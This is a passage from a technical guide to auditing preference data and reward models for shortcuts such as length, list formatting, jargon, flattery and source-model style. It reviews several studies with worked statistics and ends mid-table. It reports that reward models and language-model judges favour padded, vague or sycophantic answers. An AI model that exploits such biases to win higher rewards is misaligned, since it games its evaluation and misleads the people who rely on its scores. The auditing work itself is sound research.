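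An AUPRC means little without the share of harmful examples, because a classifier that ranks responses at random has an AUPRC equal to that share. In this dataset, 0.05 is close to chance and 0.4 is a strong result. If half the responses were harmful, 0.4 would be worse than chance.

| Labels | Metric | Score without any signal |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs in shuffled order | Accuracy | 50% |
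| Single responses, both labels common | AUROC | 0.5 |
| Single responses, harm rare | AUPRC | Share of harmful examples, such as 0.037 |
| Single responses, harm rare, fixed threshold | F1 for the harmful label | 0.07 for flagging everything, at 3.66% harmful |

F1, the last metric in the table, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It depends on the threshold, so the auditor has to choose one on separate validation data. Mishra and colleagues chose thresholds separately for the prompt alone and for the prompt with its response. A threshold that suits full responses would have put the prompt-only scores at a disadvantage.

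Rare labels also make a score less precise than the size of the test set suggests. Their test set had 6,998 responses, but only about 250 were harmful, so the best classifier's AUPRC of 0.885 had a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.93. During training, an auditor can repeat harmful examples or give them more weight so that the baseline doesn't ignore them, but the test set should keep its natural proportions.

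### A worked example with length

The numbers in this example are invented. An auditor tests the rule "the longer response wins" on 1,000 preference pairs, and the rule is right on 620 of them. The auditor expected 50 to 55% and wants to know how precise the 62% is.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. For n independent examples and an accuracy of p, the standard error is

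SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000) = 0.0153

The 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE, or 59.0 to 65.0%. For small samples or accuracies near 0 or 100%, the Wilson interval is more reliable. Here it gives the same answer to one decimal place.

Now suppose the 1,000 pairs come from 250 prompts, with four pairs each. Some prompts call for detail, so the longer response tends to win all four of their pairs. Others call for a short answer, and the rule tends to fail on all four. The pairs then carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the rule's results on pairs from the same prompt, the variance grows by the design effect:

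1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5

The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of this, about 1.58, to 0.0243. The interval widens to 57.2–66.8%, the same as for 400 independent pairs. Its lower end is still above the 55% the auditor had allowed for, so length predicts preference better than expected.

When groups differ in size, Miller's clustered standard error does the same job. It adds the products of deviations for every two examples in the same group:

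SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different examples from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. When the groups are the same size and the correlation is constant, this reduces to the design effect. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

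AUROC and AUPRC have no such simple formula, so the auditor needs a bootstrap. In the example, the auditor draws 250 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all four pairs of each, and computes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Drawing single pairs would bring back the original error. Chandrahas's library resamples whole groups. The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts are in the test set, so if a baseline's result varies between training runs, the auditor also needs to train it several times with different random seeds.

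By the same arithmetic, an auditor needs about 2,200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 53%, or about 5,400 pairs with a design effect of 2.5. A score near 50% on 200 pairs is therefore weak evidence that length doesn't matter.

Suppose next that a model trained on the full input gets 75% of the same 1,000 pairs right. The baseline that uses only length scores 12 points above chance, compared with 25 for the full model. We can't conclude from this that about half of the full model's success comes from length.

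The longer response won 620 of the pairs and the shorter one won 380. A model with 750 correct answers, or 75%, could be right on all 620 pairs where the longer response won and on only 130 of the other 380, in which case it probably leans towards long responses. Another model with the same score could be right on all 380 pairs where the shorter response won and on 370 of the 620, in which case it leans towards short responses, if anything. The auditor should at least report the full model's accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair.

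Even the first pattern wouldn't prove that the model uses length, since longer responses might win because they contain more correct information. Reliance on a feature also varies between models trained on the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava removed ten suspicious features from MultiNLI examples and found that nine of them affected BERT's predictions, but only six affected the predictions of RoBERTa, a similar model.

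### What the full input adds beyond the slice

Points above chance are also an awkward unit because different slices of the input can recover the same points, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined, is a better measure of what the rest of the input contributes.

Ordinary information theory measures how much an input reveals about a label to someone with unlimited computing power. By that standard, encrypting a text removes nothing, because the message is still there. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use this example to explain why a practical measure has to depend on the model. Usable information counts only what a given family of models, V, can extract:

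I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

X is the input, Y is the correct label, and f[X](Y) is the probability that model f gives to Y when it sees X. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any model in the family can reach. H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y), where the model gets an empty input ∅ instead. Usable information is H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), measured in bits. For balanced preference pairs, H_V(Y) is 1 bit, so usable information runs from 0 to 1 bit.

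The auditor estimates it by fine-tuning one model on the real inputs and another of the same kind on empty strings, then averaging the difference between their losses on held-out examples. Overfitting distorts this estimate sooner than it distorts accuracy, because the probability a model assigns to the correct label starts to fall long before the model gets the label wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw the estimates for SNLI fall sharply over ten rounds of training while test accuracy barely changed.

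In the invented example, suppose the length rule always gives the longer response a probability of 0.62. Its average loss is 0.958 bits, which is 0.042 bits better than chance. If the full-input model always gives its choice a probability of 0.75, its average loss is 0.811 bits, which is 0.189 bits better than chance. The length rule's gain over chance is therefore 48% of the full-input model's gain in accuracy points, but only 22% in bits. Neither figure is the share of the model's success that is due to length, and the difference between them shows how much such a share depends on the scale used.

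To find what the full input adds once the slice φ(X) is known, the auditor can use the conditional form:

I_V(X → Y | φ(X)) = H_V(Y | φ(X)) − H_V(Y | φ(X) and X)

This again takes two models, one that gets only the slice and one that gets the slice followed by the full input. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) used the language model T5-base to apply it to SHP, a set of preferences taken from votes on Reddit comments. The full text held 0.117 bits of usable information, and the difference in length alone held 0.066. Given the length, the text added another 0.069 bits.

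Subtracting 0.066 from 0.117 would have given 0.051, which is too low. The text and the stated length together provide 0.066 + 0.069 = 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 from the text alone. The text already contains its own length, but T5 may not be good at counting words, so stating the number makes the length easier to use. Some of the difference could also be estimation error.

Zhang and colleagues turn such figures into pass-or-fail tests. They call a slice "sufficient" if the full input adds less than a small tolerance, which they set at 0.01 bits. Length in SHP isn't sufficient, since the text adds 0.069 bits. The result can depend on the tolerance. In a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, the text held 0.649 bits for another model, DistilGPT2, and a list of offensive words held 0.563, a difference of 0.086. Zhang and colleagues note that a test requiring the words not to be sufficient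 would therefore pass with a tolerance of 0.01 and fail with 0.1. An auditor who wants a pass-or-fail result should fix the tolerance in advance.

### What an audit report should state

Miller recommends giving the number of examples, the number of groups and the standard error with every score. For a partial-input audit, a reader also needs to know how the auditor built the baseline. A complete report states:

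- the dataset, its version, and any examples the auditor removed
- the slice, with exact definitions (for length, whether it counts words, characters or tokens)
- the score the auditor expected, and why
- the model, its settings, and the number of training runs
- what the split kept together, and how many groups were in the test set
- the balance of labels, the metric, and the score that chance would give
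- the result, its interval, and how the interval allows for groups
- the permutation test, if there was one, and the number of shuffles
- the score of a full-input model of the same kind on the same test examples
- every other slice and model the auditor tried, including those that found nothing

The auditor should also publish the code and the prediction for each example. The predictions let a reader compare two models on the same examples, which usually gives a narrower interval for the difference than comparing their overall scores.

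For the invented audit, the main entry might read: "The baseline uses only the difference in word count and picks the longer response. We expected 50 to 55% accuracy. We used separate training prompts to decide whether to favor longer or shorter responses, then tested the baseline on 1,000 pairs from 250 prompts. Its accuracy was 62.0% (95% interval 57.2 to 66.8%, grouped by prompt), where chance is 50%. The full-input model scored 75.0% on the same pairs. We tried no other slices."

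## Testing preference data for length, style and source model

Researchers noticed early on that language models write longer answers after training on human feedback, and many attributed this to the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the increase to the reward models and the preference data behind them. The models it studied are old by now, but the paper follows the problem from a skewed dataset to a language model that writes longer answers.

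### Length in three early datasets

The labels in their three datasets came from different sources. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, labeled by people who compared the answers. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and the labels came from the prompts rather than from a comparison of the replies. The rejected replies were written from prompts with added instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

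| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response is the chosen one (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Reward model's accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 70 | 80 |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate after training on the reward model (%) | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Win rate after training on length alone (%) | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers (%) | 48 | 57 | 52 |

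On WebGPT, the rule "the longer response wins" is right 55.7% of the time. With 19,600 pairs, the 95% interval is less than one percentage point either way, so the skew is real but small. The reward model's preference for longer responses is much stronger. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and found an average correlation of 0.72 between the reward model's scores and the answers' lengths.

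To find out how a small length imbalance could lead to such a strong preference for longer responses, they followed the reward models through training. For each training pair, they recorded how far the model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, whether its ranking was right or wrong. The models seem to have learned to favor length from a small set of easy pairs and then applied that preference to the rest.

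Next, they trained language models on these rewards. Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To isolate the effect of length on the reward, they sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02, or 2% of the gain, among answers of similar length. This share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

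Then they dropped the reward model altogether and rewarded length:

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

L is a target length, set separately for each dataset. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and an answer 0.5 or 1.5 times that length scores 0.5. Language models that imitate human annotators then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. Training on length gave win rates of 56 to 64%, about the same as the 58 to 63% from training on the learned reward.

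These judges might favour length themselves, a possibility the last row of the table addresses. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained model, but won only 48% of the time. So the training changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, a standard part of this kind of training, kept the model from padding its answers with repetition and pushed it towards more descriptive ones. Without the penalty, the WebGPT and RLCD answers were longer still and won less often. The experiment shows that on this test, a reward with no information about quality did as well as one learned from thousands of preferences, but not that longer answers are better.

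### Do people want longer answers?

None of this proves that length is an artifact. An answer may be longer because it explains more, and Singhal and colleagues accept that it may be legitimate to optimise for length. Someone asking why a program crashes could reasonably upvote the answer that gives the cause as well as the fix. On that view, the 59.6% on Stack reflects readers' preferences.

The argument works less well for RLCD, which has the strongest skew of the three. Its 63.1% can't reflect anyone's preference for longer answers, because it comes from how a language model writes under different instructions. Some evidence from Stack also counts against the argument. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the pairs by length before training the reward model, the resulting answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated judges chose the shorter ones 57% of the time.

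A better test is to give people two answers with the same content, one of them wordier. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. A language model rewrote each answer to make it wordier, then rewrote the wordy version to make it concise again. Both answers in a pair had therefore been rewritten, so any damage from rewriting should affect both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

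The AI models in the study picked the wordier answer 60.1% of the time, more often than people did. The pairs weren't perfectly matched. In one, the longer answer about exercise adds the useful detail that people should do it "for at least 30 minutes daily". But this should have made the longer answers more attractive to people, so it doesn't explain why people chose them less often than the models did.

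This is evidence that reward models overvalue padding. It doesn't show how much people value a longer answer that says more, which will vary with the question. An auditor can't distinguish padding from added content using a length score alone. To check, the auditor can take a sample of pairs with very different lengths and ask readers, without showing them the labels, whether the longer response adds anything relevant. The auditor then applies the length rule only to the pairs where it adds nothing relevant. If the longer response is still preferred in clearly more than half of those pairs, length is an artifact for almost any purpose a developer might have.

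### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues built similar pairs for four other features: structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset, and three general-purpose language models acting as judges. They also measured how often each feature appeared in the chosen and rejected responses of 2,500 Skywork pairs, which makes it possible to compare the skew in the data with the models' preferences and people's preferences.

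Lists were preferred in the Skywork data, by the reward models and by people. When only one response in a Skywork pair had list formatting, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time. Their choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. An auditor who treated list formatting as an artifact because of the 65.5% figure would be removing something that people wanted, at least in this experiment.

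Jargon gives the opposite result. The skew in the data was slight: the jargon-heavy response was chosen 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the rewritten pairs, which is worse than chance. They did equally badly on vagueness. So the size of the skew in a dataset is a poor predictor of how far a model's preferences will differ from people's.

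On sycophancy, the reward models picked the flattering answer about as often as people did, but the general-purpose judges picked it roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. With only 100 pairs per feature, a human rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The judges' rates are well outside that margin, but small differences between people and the reward models could be due to chance.

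Averaged across the five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. The difference in sign seems more important, since on average the models favoured features that people slightly disliked.

They suggest that reward models amplify small skews in their training data. The results fit that account but don't establish it, because the study has no comparison model trained on data without the skew. The general-purpose judges, which are not Skywork reward models, also leaned towards vague and flattering answers, so some of this tendency may come from the underlying language models.

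### Source model and recruitment wave

The effects of length and style are hard to separate from the effect of the source model, since each language model has its own writing habits. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) studies all three together in two datasets with unusually rich metadata. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked to chatbots and rated the responses from 1 to 100. The first responses in each conversation came from a pool of 21 models, and the model with the highest-rated response then wrote all the later ones. This gives 57,900 preference pairs. The second dataset, which the paper calls COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs in the English-language part used for the study. In this dataset, a single model wrote all four responses, and the user picked the best.

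They trained the same kind of reward model on 25 different subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of these models and absent for the other five. All of a user's pairs stayed on the same side of the split. For each pair they calculated

M = average P(chosen preferred), pair in training − average P(chosen preferred), pair held out

where P is the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula. They call M counterfactual memorization. Suppose the models give the chosen response a probability of 0.95 after training on the pair and 0.40 otherwise. Then M is 0.55, and the models got the pair right by memorising it. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, M is only 0.05, because what the models learned from other pairs was already enough. But a pair with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10 also has an M of 0.05, so Verhoeven and colleagues analysed the two averages separately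 as well.

To explain these numbers, they collected 84 features of each response, including its length, emotional tone, politeness and whether it complied with the request, and added the datasets' metadata. A small neural network then predicted each pair's results from the differences between the two responses and from facts about the user. The table shows the share of variance the features explain, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

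| Features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | COMMUNITY, in training | COMMUNITY, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Source model | 0.27 | 0.12 | does not vary | does not vary |
| Facts about the user | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Length and complexity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

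In the top row, simple features explain half of the variance in how well a reward model does on each pair, not in which response the person chose. The strongest single predictor is the strength of the preference, such as the gap between two PRISM ratings, which no baseline should get because it comes from the labels themselves. On PRISM, it was also part of the training objective, which guarantees some connection with performance on the training pairs.

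The zeros for length are hard to reconcile with the combined analysis, where length and complexity shifted the predicted held-out performance on PRISM by an average of 0.36, nearly as much as the source model did (0.44). Neither measure gives the accuracy of a length-only baseline, which would require a separate audit with the labels as the target.

The source-model result is clearer. The reward models never received the source models' names, but they consistently scored some models' responses higher than others', and the resulting ranking of source models closely matched the users' ranking. When users preferred an unpopular model's response to a popular model's, the reward models did much worse on pairs they hadn't trained on and moderately worse on pairs they had. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learn to associate a source model's style with quality and memorise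 the exceptions.

Part of the association between source model and preference is legitimate. But a reward model that has learned the styles of 21 particular chatbots may give a high score to a bad answer in a familiar style, and what it learned about those styles won't help it score responses from a model outside the pool. An auditor can measure how much the labels depend on source with a baseline that picks the response from whichever model won more often in the training data. On PRISM this is possible only for the first turn of each conversation, because both responses in later turns come from the same model.

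On COMMUNITY, reward models did far worse on pairs from users with no education beyond secondary school when they hadn't trained on those pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had designed to bring in less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore interpreted the result as memorisation of a quirk in how the dataset was assembled.

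That reading may be right, but education and recruitment wave overlap too much in this data to separate their effects. Recruitment wave also differs from the usual artifact because both responses in a pair share it, so it can only matter in combination with something about the responses. The simplest explanation is that these users had different tastes, which a model trained mostly on other people would fail to predict. An auditor would want to know that too, but the remedy is to collect more data from such users, not to remove a shortcut.

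Length and compliance had similar effects to each other. On PRISM, the reward models did better on unseen pairs when the chosen response was longer or more complex, and training on a pair weakened this effect. The pairs they had to memorise often had very short chosen responses, some of a single word. Among the behaviours that Verhoeven and colleagues labelled, such as disclaimers, refusals and flattery, compliance helped most. The models did better on a pair when the chosen response did what the user asked and the rejected one did not, and they had to memorise the cases where users preferred a refusal. When such a reward model meets an unfamiliar prompt, it will therefore tend to reward the longer and more obliging answer. (COMMUNITY has too few refusals to test this properly.)

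These reward models had only 1 billion parameters, and each pair was held out only five times, so the estimates for single pairs are noisy. Repeating the experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results.

### Surface patterns in RewardBench 2

An artifact in a benchmark distorts the comparison between reward models, even if none of them was trained on that benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their rule search on each subset of RewardBench 2 but did not test whether any reward model relies on the rules.

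They report an odds ratio and a precision for each rule. If a share p of responses is rejected, the odds of rejection are p/(1 − p). In the Focus subset, 82% of responses with more than 300 words are rejected, so the odds are 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The odds ratio of 6.39 means these odds are 6.39 times as high as for shorter responses, so the odds for shorter responses are about 0.71, which is a rejection rate of 42%. The last column of the table comes from this calculation.

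| Subset and pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share with that label, pattern present (%) | Share with that label, pattern absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus: over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82 | 42 |
| Focus: more than 3 bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81 | 41 |
| Focus: "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92 | 70 |
| Safety: apology | Chosen | 25.5 | 89 | 24 |
| Math: "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86 | 21 |
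| Factuality: section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47 | 24 |

The 82% precision should be compared with the share of all Focus responses that are rejected. For every pattern, that share must lie between the values in the last two columns. The row for "In summary," gives a lower bound of 70%, and the row for responses over ten times as long as the prompt gives an upper bound of 78%. These bounds are consistent with three rejected responses for every chosen one, or 75%. At that rate, a long response is only about 7 points more likely to be rejected than the average response.

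Short responses in Focus are more predictive than long ones. If 75% of responses are rejected overall, roughly four in five Focus responses have more than 300 words. Those with 300 words or fewer are chosen 58% of the time, compared with 25% overall. Section headers in Factuality are more predictive than their 47% precision suggests, because that is nearly double the share of chosen responses in the subset.

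The Focus patterns run opposite to the familiar format bias in reward models, although Ravuru and Srivastava present them as independent confirmation of it. Reward models with that bias favour long, list-heavy answers, which tend to lose in Focus, so the bias would lower a model's score. A reward model that penalises length would gain an unearned advantage. This could happen in practice, since *One Bias After Another* found newer reward models that penalise long answers. The same applies to the Ties subset, where responses much longer than the prompt are also more likely to be rejected.

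The apology pattern in Safety has a much larger odds ratio, 25.5, but applies to far fewer responses. About a quarter of Safety responses are chosen overall, barely more than the 24% of those without an apology, so the pattern can occur in only a few responses in every hundred. A baseline that used only this pattern would hardly beat chance. Some of the signal is probably legitimate too, because an apology there often indicates a refusal, and refusing is often the right response to a harmful request.

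Some statistically sound patterns aren't worth acting on. In Ties, responses that name the Hogwarts houses from *Harry Potter* were more likely to be chosen (odds ratio 3.6), but this pattern reflects the topic of only one or two questions. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules passed the tests. The subset may be clean, or its artifacts may not fit the kind of rule tested.

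### The checks on Personalized RewardBench

Some developers now check for artifacts before releasing a benchmark. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, did so for 2,830 pairs of answers that test whether reward models can serve an individual user's needs. Each question comes with a list of things the user cares about. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, following the list for the chosen one and avoiding it for the rejected one. The paper's results don't support its conclusion that this procedure introduces "no exploitable stylistic shortcut".

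The most relevant check uses two partial-input baselines, both logistic regressions. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used five measures of style: number of tokens, number of sentences, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density.

| Accuracy (%) | Art | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0 | 64.5 | 61.4 |
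| Five measures of style | 62.4 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| Best reward model | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

All six results are well above 50%, the score for data without any stylistic signal. The test sets held a fifth of each domain, or about 150 to 215 pairs, and even the lowest score, 61.4%, has a 95% interval of roughly 55 to 68%. Ma and colleagues infer that style can't reliably separate the two kinds of answer because neither baseline exceeds 65%, but the right comparison is with 50%. On Art, nine of the 17 off-the-shelf reward models they tested scored below the function-word baseline.

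The baselines may also understate the problem. If they labelled one answer at a time, they would find it easier to pick the better of two. With independent, bell-shaped scores, 65% accuracy on single answers corresponds to about 71% on pairs, which would bring the style baseline close to the best reward model on Art.

Some of this signal could be legitimate. An answer written for a particular person may use "you" and "your" more often, and both could count as function words. Unlike ordinary reward models, the baselines were also trained on the benchmark's own answers, so a reward model may not use these cues.

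The other two checks are weaker. Ma and colleagues found that chosen and rejected answers share much of their wording, and that the chosen ones overlap more with the user's list. The second finding confirms that the intended signal is present. Neither finding rules out an artifact, since an artifact can consist of just a few words, such as "not" in SNLI.

They also had a language model paraphrase every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that the reward models don't depend on exact wording, but a paraphrase can keep an answer's length and number of sentences, so the models could still depend on those. It is also unclear why one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averages 68.5% across the three domains in the main results but 62.0% before paraphrasing in this check. That 6.5-point gap is about three times the largest change from paraphrasing.

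The preferred and rejected answers also differ in general quality, although Ma and colleagues state that they differ only in how well they serve the individual user. Human raters scored them very differently on that measure, about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5, but they also rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model could often pick the right answer on general quality alone, which may partly explain why the best one reached 76% without any information about the user.

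The benchmark is still useful. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 98 to 99% of the time when given the user's list, so the list contains much information that style and general quality do not. But a score of 65% is no evidence of personalisation. Ma and colleagues could test how much of the stylistic signal remains after paraphrasing by retraining their two baselines on the paraphrased answers and checking how close their accuracy comes to 50%.

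## Testing preference data with the prompt removed or the response cut short

Baselines that use only length or style discard nearly everything in a response. An auditor can also remove the prompt and keep the whole response, or keep the prompt and only the beginning of each response.

### Why a reward model can learn without the prompt

Suppose a preference dataset contains the prompt "Which planet is the largest?", with "Jupiter" chosen over "Saturn". If those two answers appear nowhere else in the data, a reward model can fit the pair by always scoring "Jupiter" above "Saturn". It would need the prompt only if another pair reversed the preference, for example with "Saturn" chosen over "Jupiter" for "Which planet has the brightest rings?"

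Real datasets rarely contain such pairs, because almost every response occurs only once. Learning to judge how well a response fits its prompt may help a model on new pairs, but the model can lower its training loss without learning this.

### Replacing the prompt with a random one

Mao and colleagues tested how much the preferences of QRM-Llama3-8B, a publicly available reward model, depend on the prompt. They took response pairs from two of the model's training datasets and computed the reward gap for each pair, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. They then replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values, so on these pairs the model's preference depended mostly on the responses.

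The model may still have detected that the prompts were wrong. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to score each response with its own prompt and with four random ones. Responses scored highest with their own prompt 88 to 99% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model.

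The two findings are compatible because the reward gap stays the same when both responses' scores change by the same amount. If the two responses score 5 and 3 with the true prompt and 1 and −1 with a wrong one, the model has clearly reacted to the mismatch, but the gap is 2 in both cases.

An unchanged gap isn't necessarily a mistake either. With a random prompt, both responses are usually off topic, so it is unclear which one a person should prefer. If someone asks about tax and gets two answers about baking, a clear and accurate one is arguably still better than a garbled one.

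A better test uses prompts that change which response is right. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) pairs each response with a prompt that asks for its style. For example, a terse, formal definition of "armed robbery" goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, casual one goes with a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. When two responses are compared under each of their prompts, a model that ignored the prompt would pick the same response both times and score 50%. Three Skywork reward models scored 64.7, 68.0 and 70.0%. They use the prompt but still get about a third of the comparisons wrong, even though the prompts are written to make the preference explicit.

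All these experiments are input ablations or similar tests, so they don't measure how well the responses alone predict a dataset's labels. Measuring that would require training a reward model without prompts, and no one appears to have published the accuracy of one trained on whole responses. In the nearest result, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to predict the six reward models' scores from the response alone, and these explained 7 to 35% of the variance. But the small models predicted scores across many prompts, not which of two responses people preferred, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate a response-only baseline would be.

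An auditor can measure how much the prompts contribute by training the same base model twice on the same preference pairs, once with the true prompts and once with a fixed string in place of every prompt, and testing both models on pairs from held-out prompts. If the first model scores 75% and the second 73%, the prompts add little to what this kind of model can learn from the dataset. The second model's 23 points above chance would still include some legitimate signal, and the auditor could estimate how much by having people judge a sample of the same pairs without prompts.

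### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a reward gap depends on the prompt. They write the gap as a sum of two parts:

Δr(x, y₁, y₂) = Δr₁(x, y₁, y₂) + Δr₂(y₁, y₂)

Δr is the reward gap between responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x. The prompt-free part, Δr₂, is the same for every prompt, and the prompt-related part, Δr₁, is the rest of the gap.

The obvious way to estimate the prompt-free part is to average each response's score over many prompts and subtract. Mao and colleagues give an example in which this fails:

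| Prompts | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of prompts | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The other 99.9% | 0 | 1 |
| Average over all prompts | 1,000 | 0.999 |

By average score, y₁ looks overwhelmingly better, but y₂ wins on 99.9% of prompts. The average is misleading here because one enormous gap outweighs 999 small ones. Mao and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores, which makes scores under different prompts incomparable. That is a good reason not to average scores in general, but it doesn't explain this example, because both responses have the same distribution of prompts and any shared shift would cancel.

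Their solution is to average preferences instead of scores. They choose Δr₂ so that

E[σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δr₂(y₁, y₂))] = 0.5

where E is the average over prompts that could have led to these two responses. In other words, they subtract the same number from the gap under every prompt and adjust it until the remaining preference averages 50%. The logistic function σ never exceeds 1, so a single huge gap can't dominate. In the example, the equation gives a prompt-free gap of about −0.998, which correctly favours y₂. The left side falls steadily as Δr₂ rises, so a binary search finds the answer without training another model.

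It is hard to know which prompts could have led to a given pair of responses. For most datasets, Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts. The result depends on p. Suppose the reward gap is 2 with the true prompt and 0 with every other prompt, so the model's preference depends entirely on the prompt. The equation still gives a prompt-free gap of 1 when p = 0.5, and 2 when p = 1. An auditor can use this method to compare pairs at the same p, but shouldn't report the result as the share of a preference that doesn't depend on the prompt.

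### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training examples. At each step they sample some pairs and estimate the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected responses in each. They train on the pairs where this gap is small or negative, and return the rest to the pool for later. If the gap is already large, the model favours the chosen response regardless of the prompt, and more training on that pair could strengthen that bias.

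They first tried this on SHP data that they had skewed so that the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs. A 1-billion-parameter reward model trained in the ordinary way averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Trained with their method, it averaged 55.8%.

In a second experiment, they made the correct label depend on the prompt. They copied SHP pairs, swapped the labels, and added an instruction to the prompt that justified the swap. If the chosen response had been the longer one, for example, the new prompt asked for a response "as short as possible". The same two responses therefore appeared with opposite labels, and only the prompt differed. With ordinary training, the model came to favour the originally rejected responses regardless of the prompt, and its RewardBench average was 46.4%. The new method reached 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from training on the original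 pairs alone.

The gains over ordinary training were larger on unmodified data, at 9 to 10 points. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy over three training runs. RRM is an earlier method that adds mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

| Base model and training data | Ordinary training (%) | RRM (%) | Small prompt-free gaps first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, RLHFlow | 72 | 77 | 82 |
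| Mistral-7B, RLHFlow | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, SHP | 63 | 67 | 72 |
| Mistral-7B, SHP | 55 | 58 | 64 |

The improvement carried over to choosing responses. When the LLaMA reward model trained on SHP picked the best of 32 responses, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

These results show that the method works, but not that it works by making the model use the prompt. Pairs with small prompt-free gaps will often be pairs that are hard for the model or that it gets wrong, and focusing training on those pairs might help for other reasons. Comparing the method with training that focuses on pairs with small total gaps would test this, but Mao and colleagues compared it only with ordinary training and RRM.

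### Removing the question from maths problems

Some reward models judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, a task that seems to require seeing the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* tested this by having a language model write several solutions to each question and selecting the one a reward model scored highest. Only the reward model's input varied. The table shows how often the selected solution was correct, averaged over four maths benchmarks.

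| Input to the reward model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, best of 16 (%) | Llama-3.2-1B, best of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
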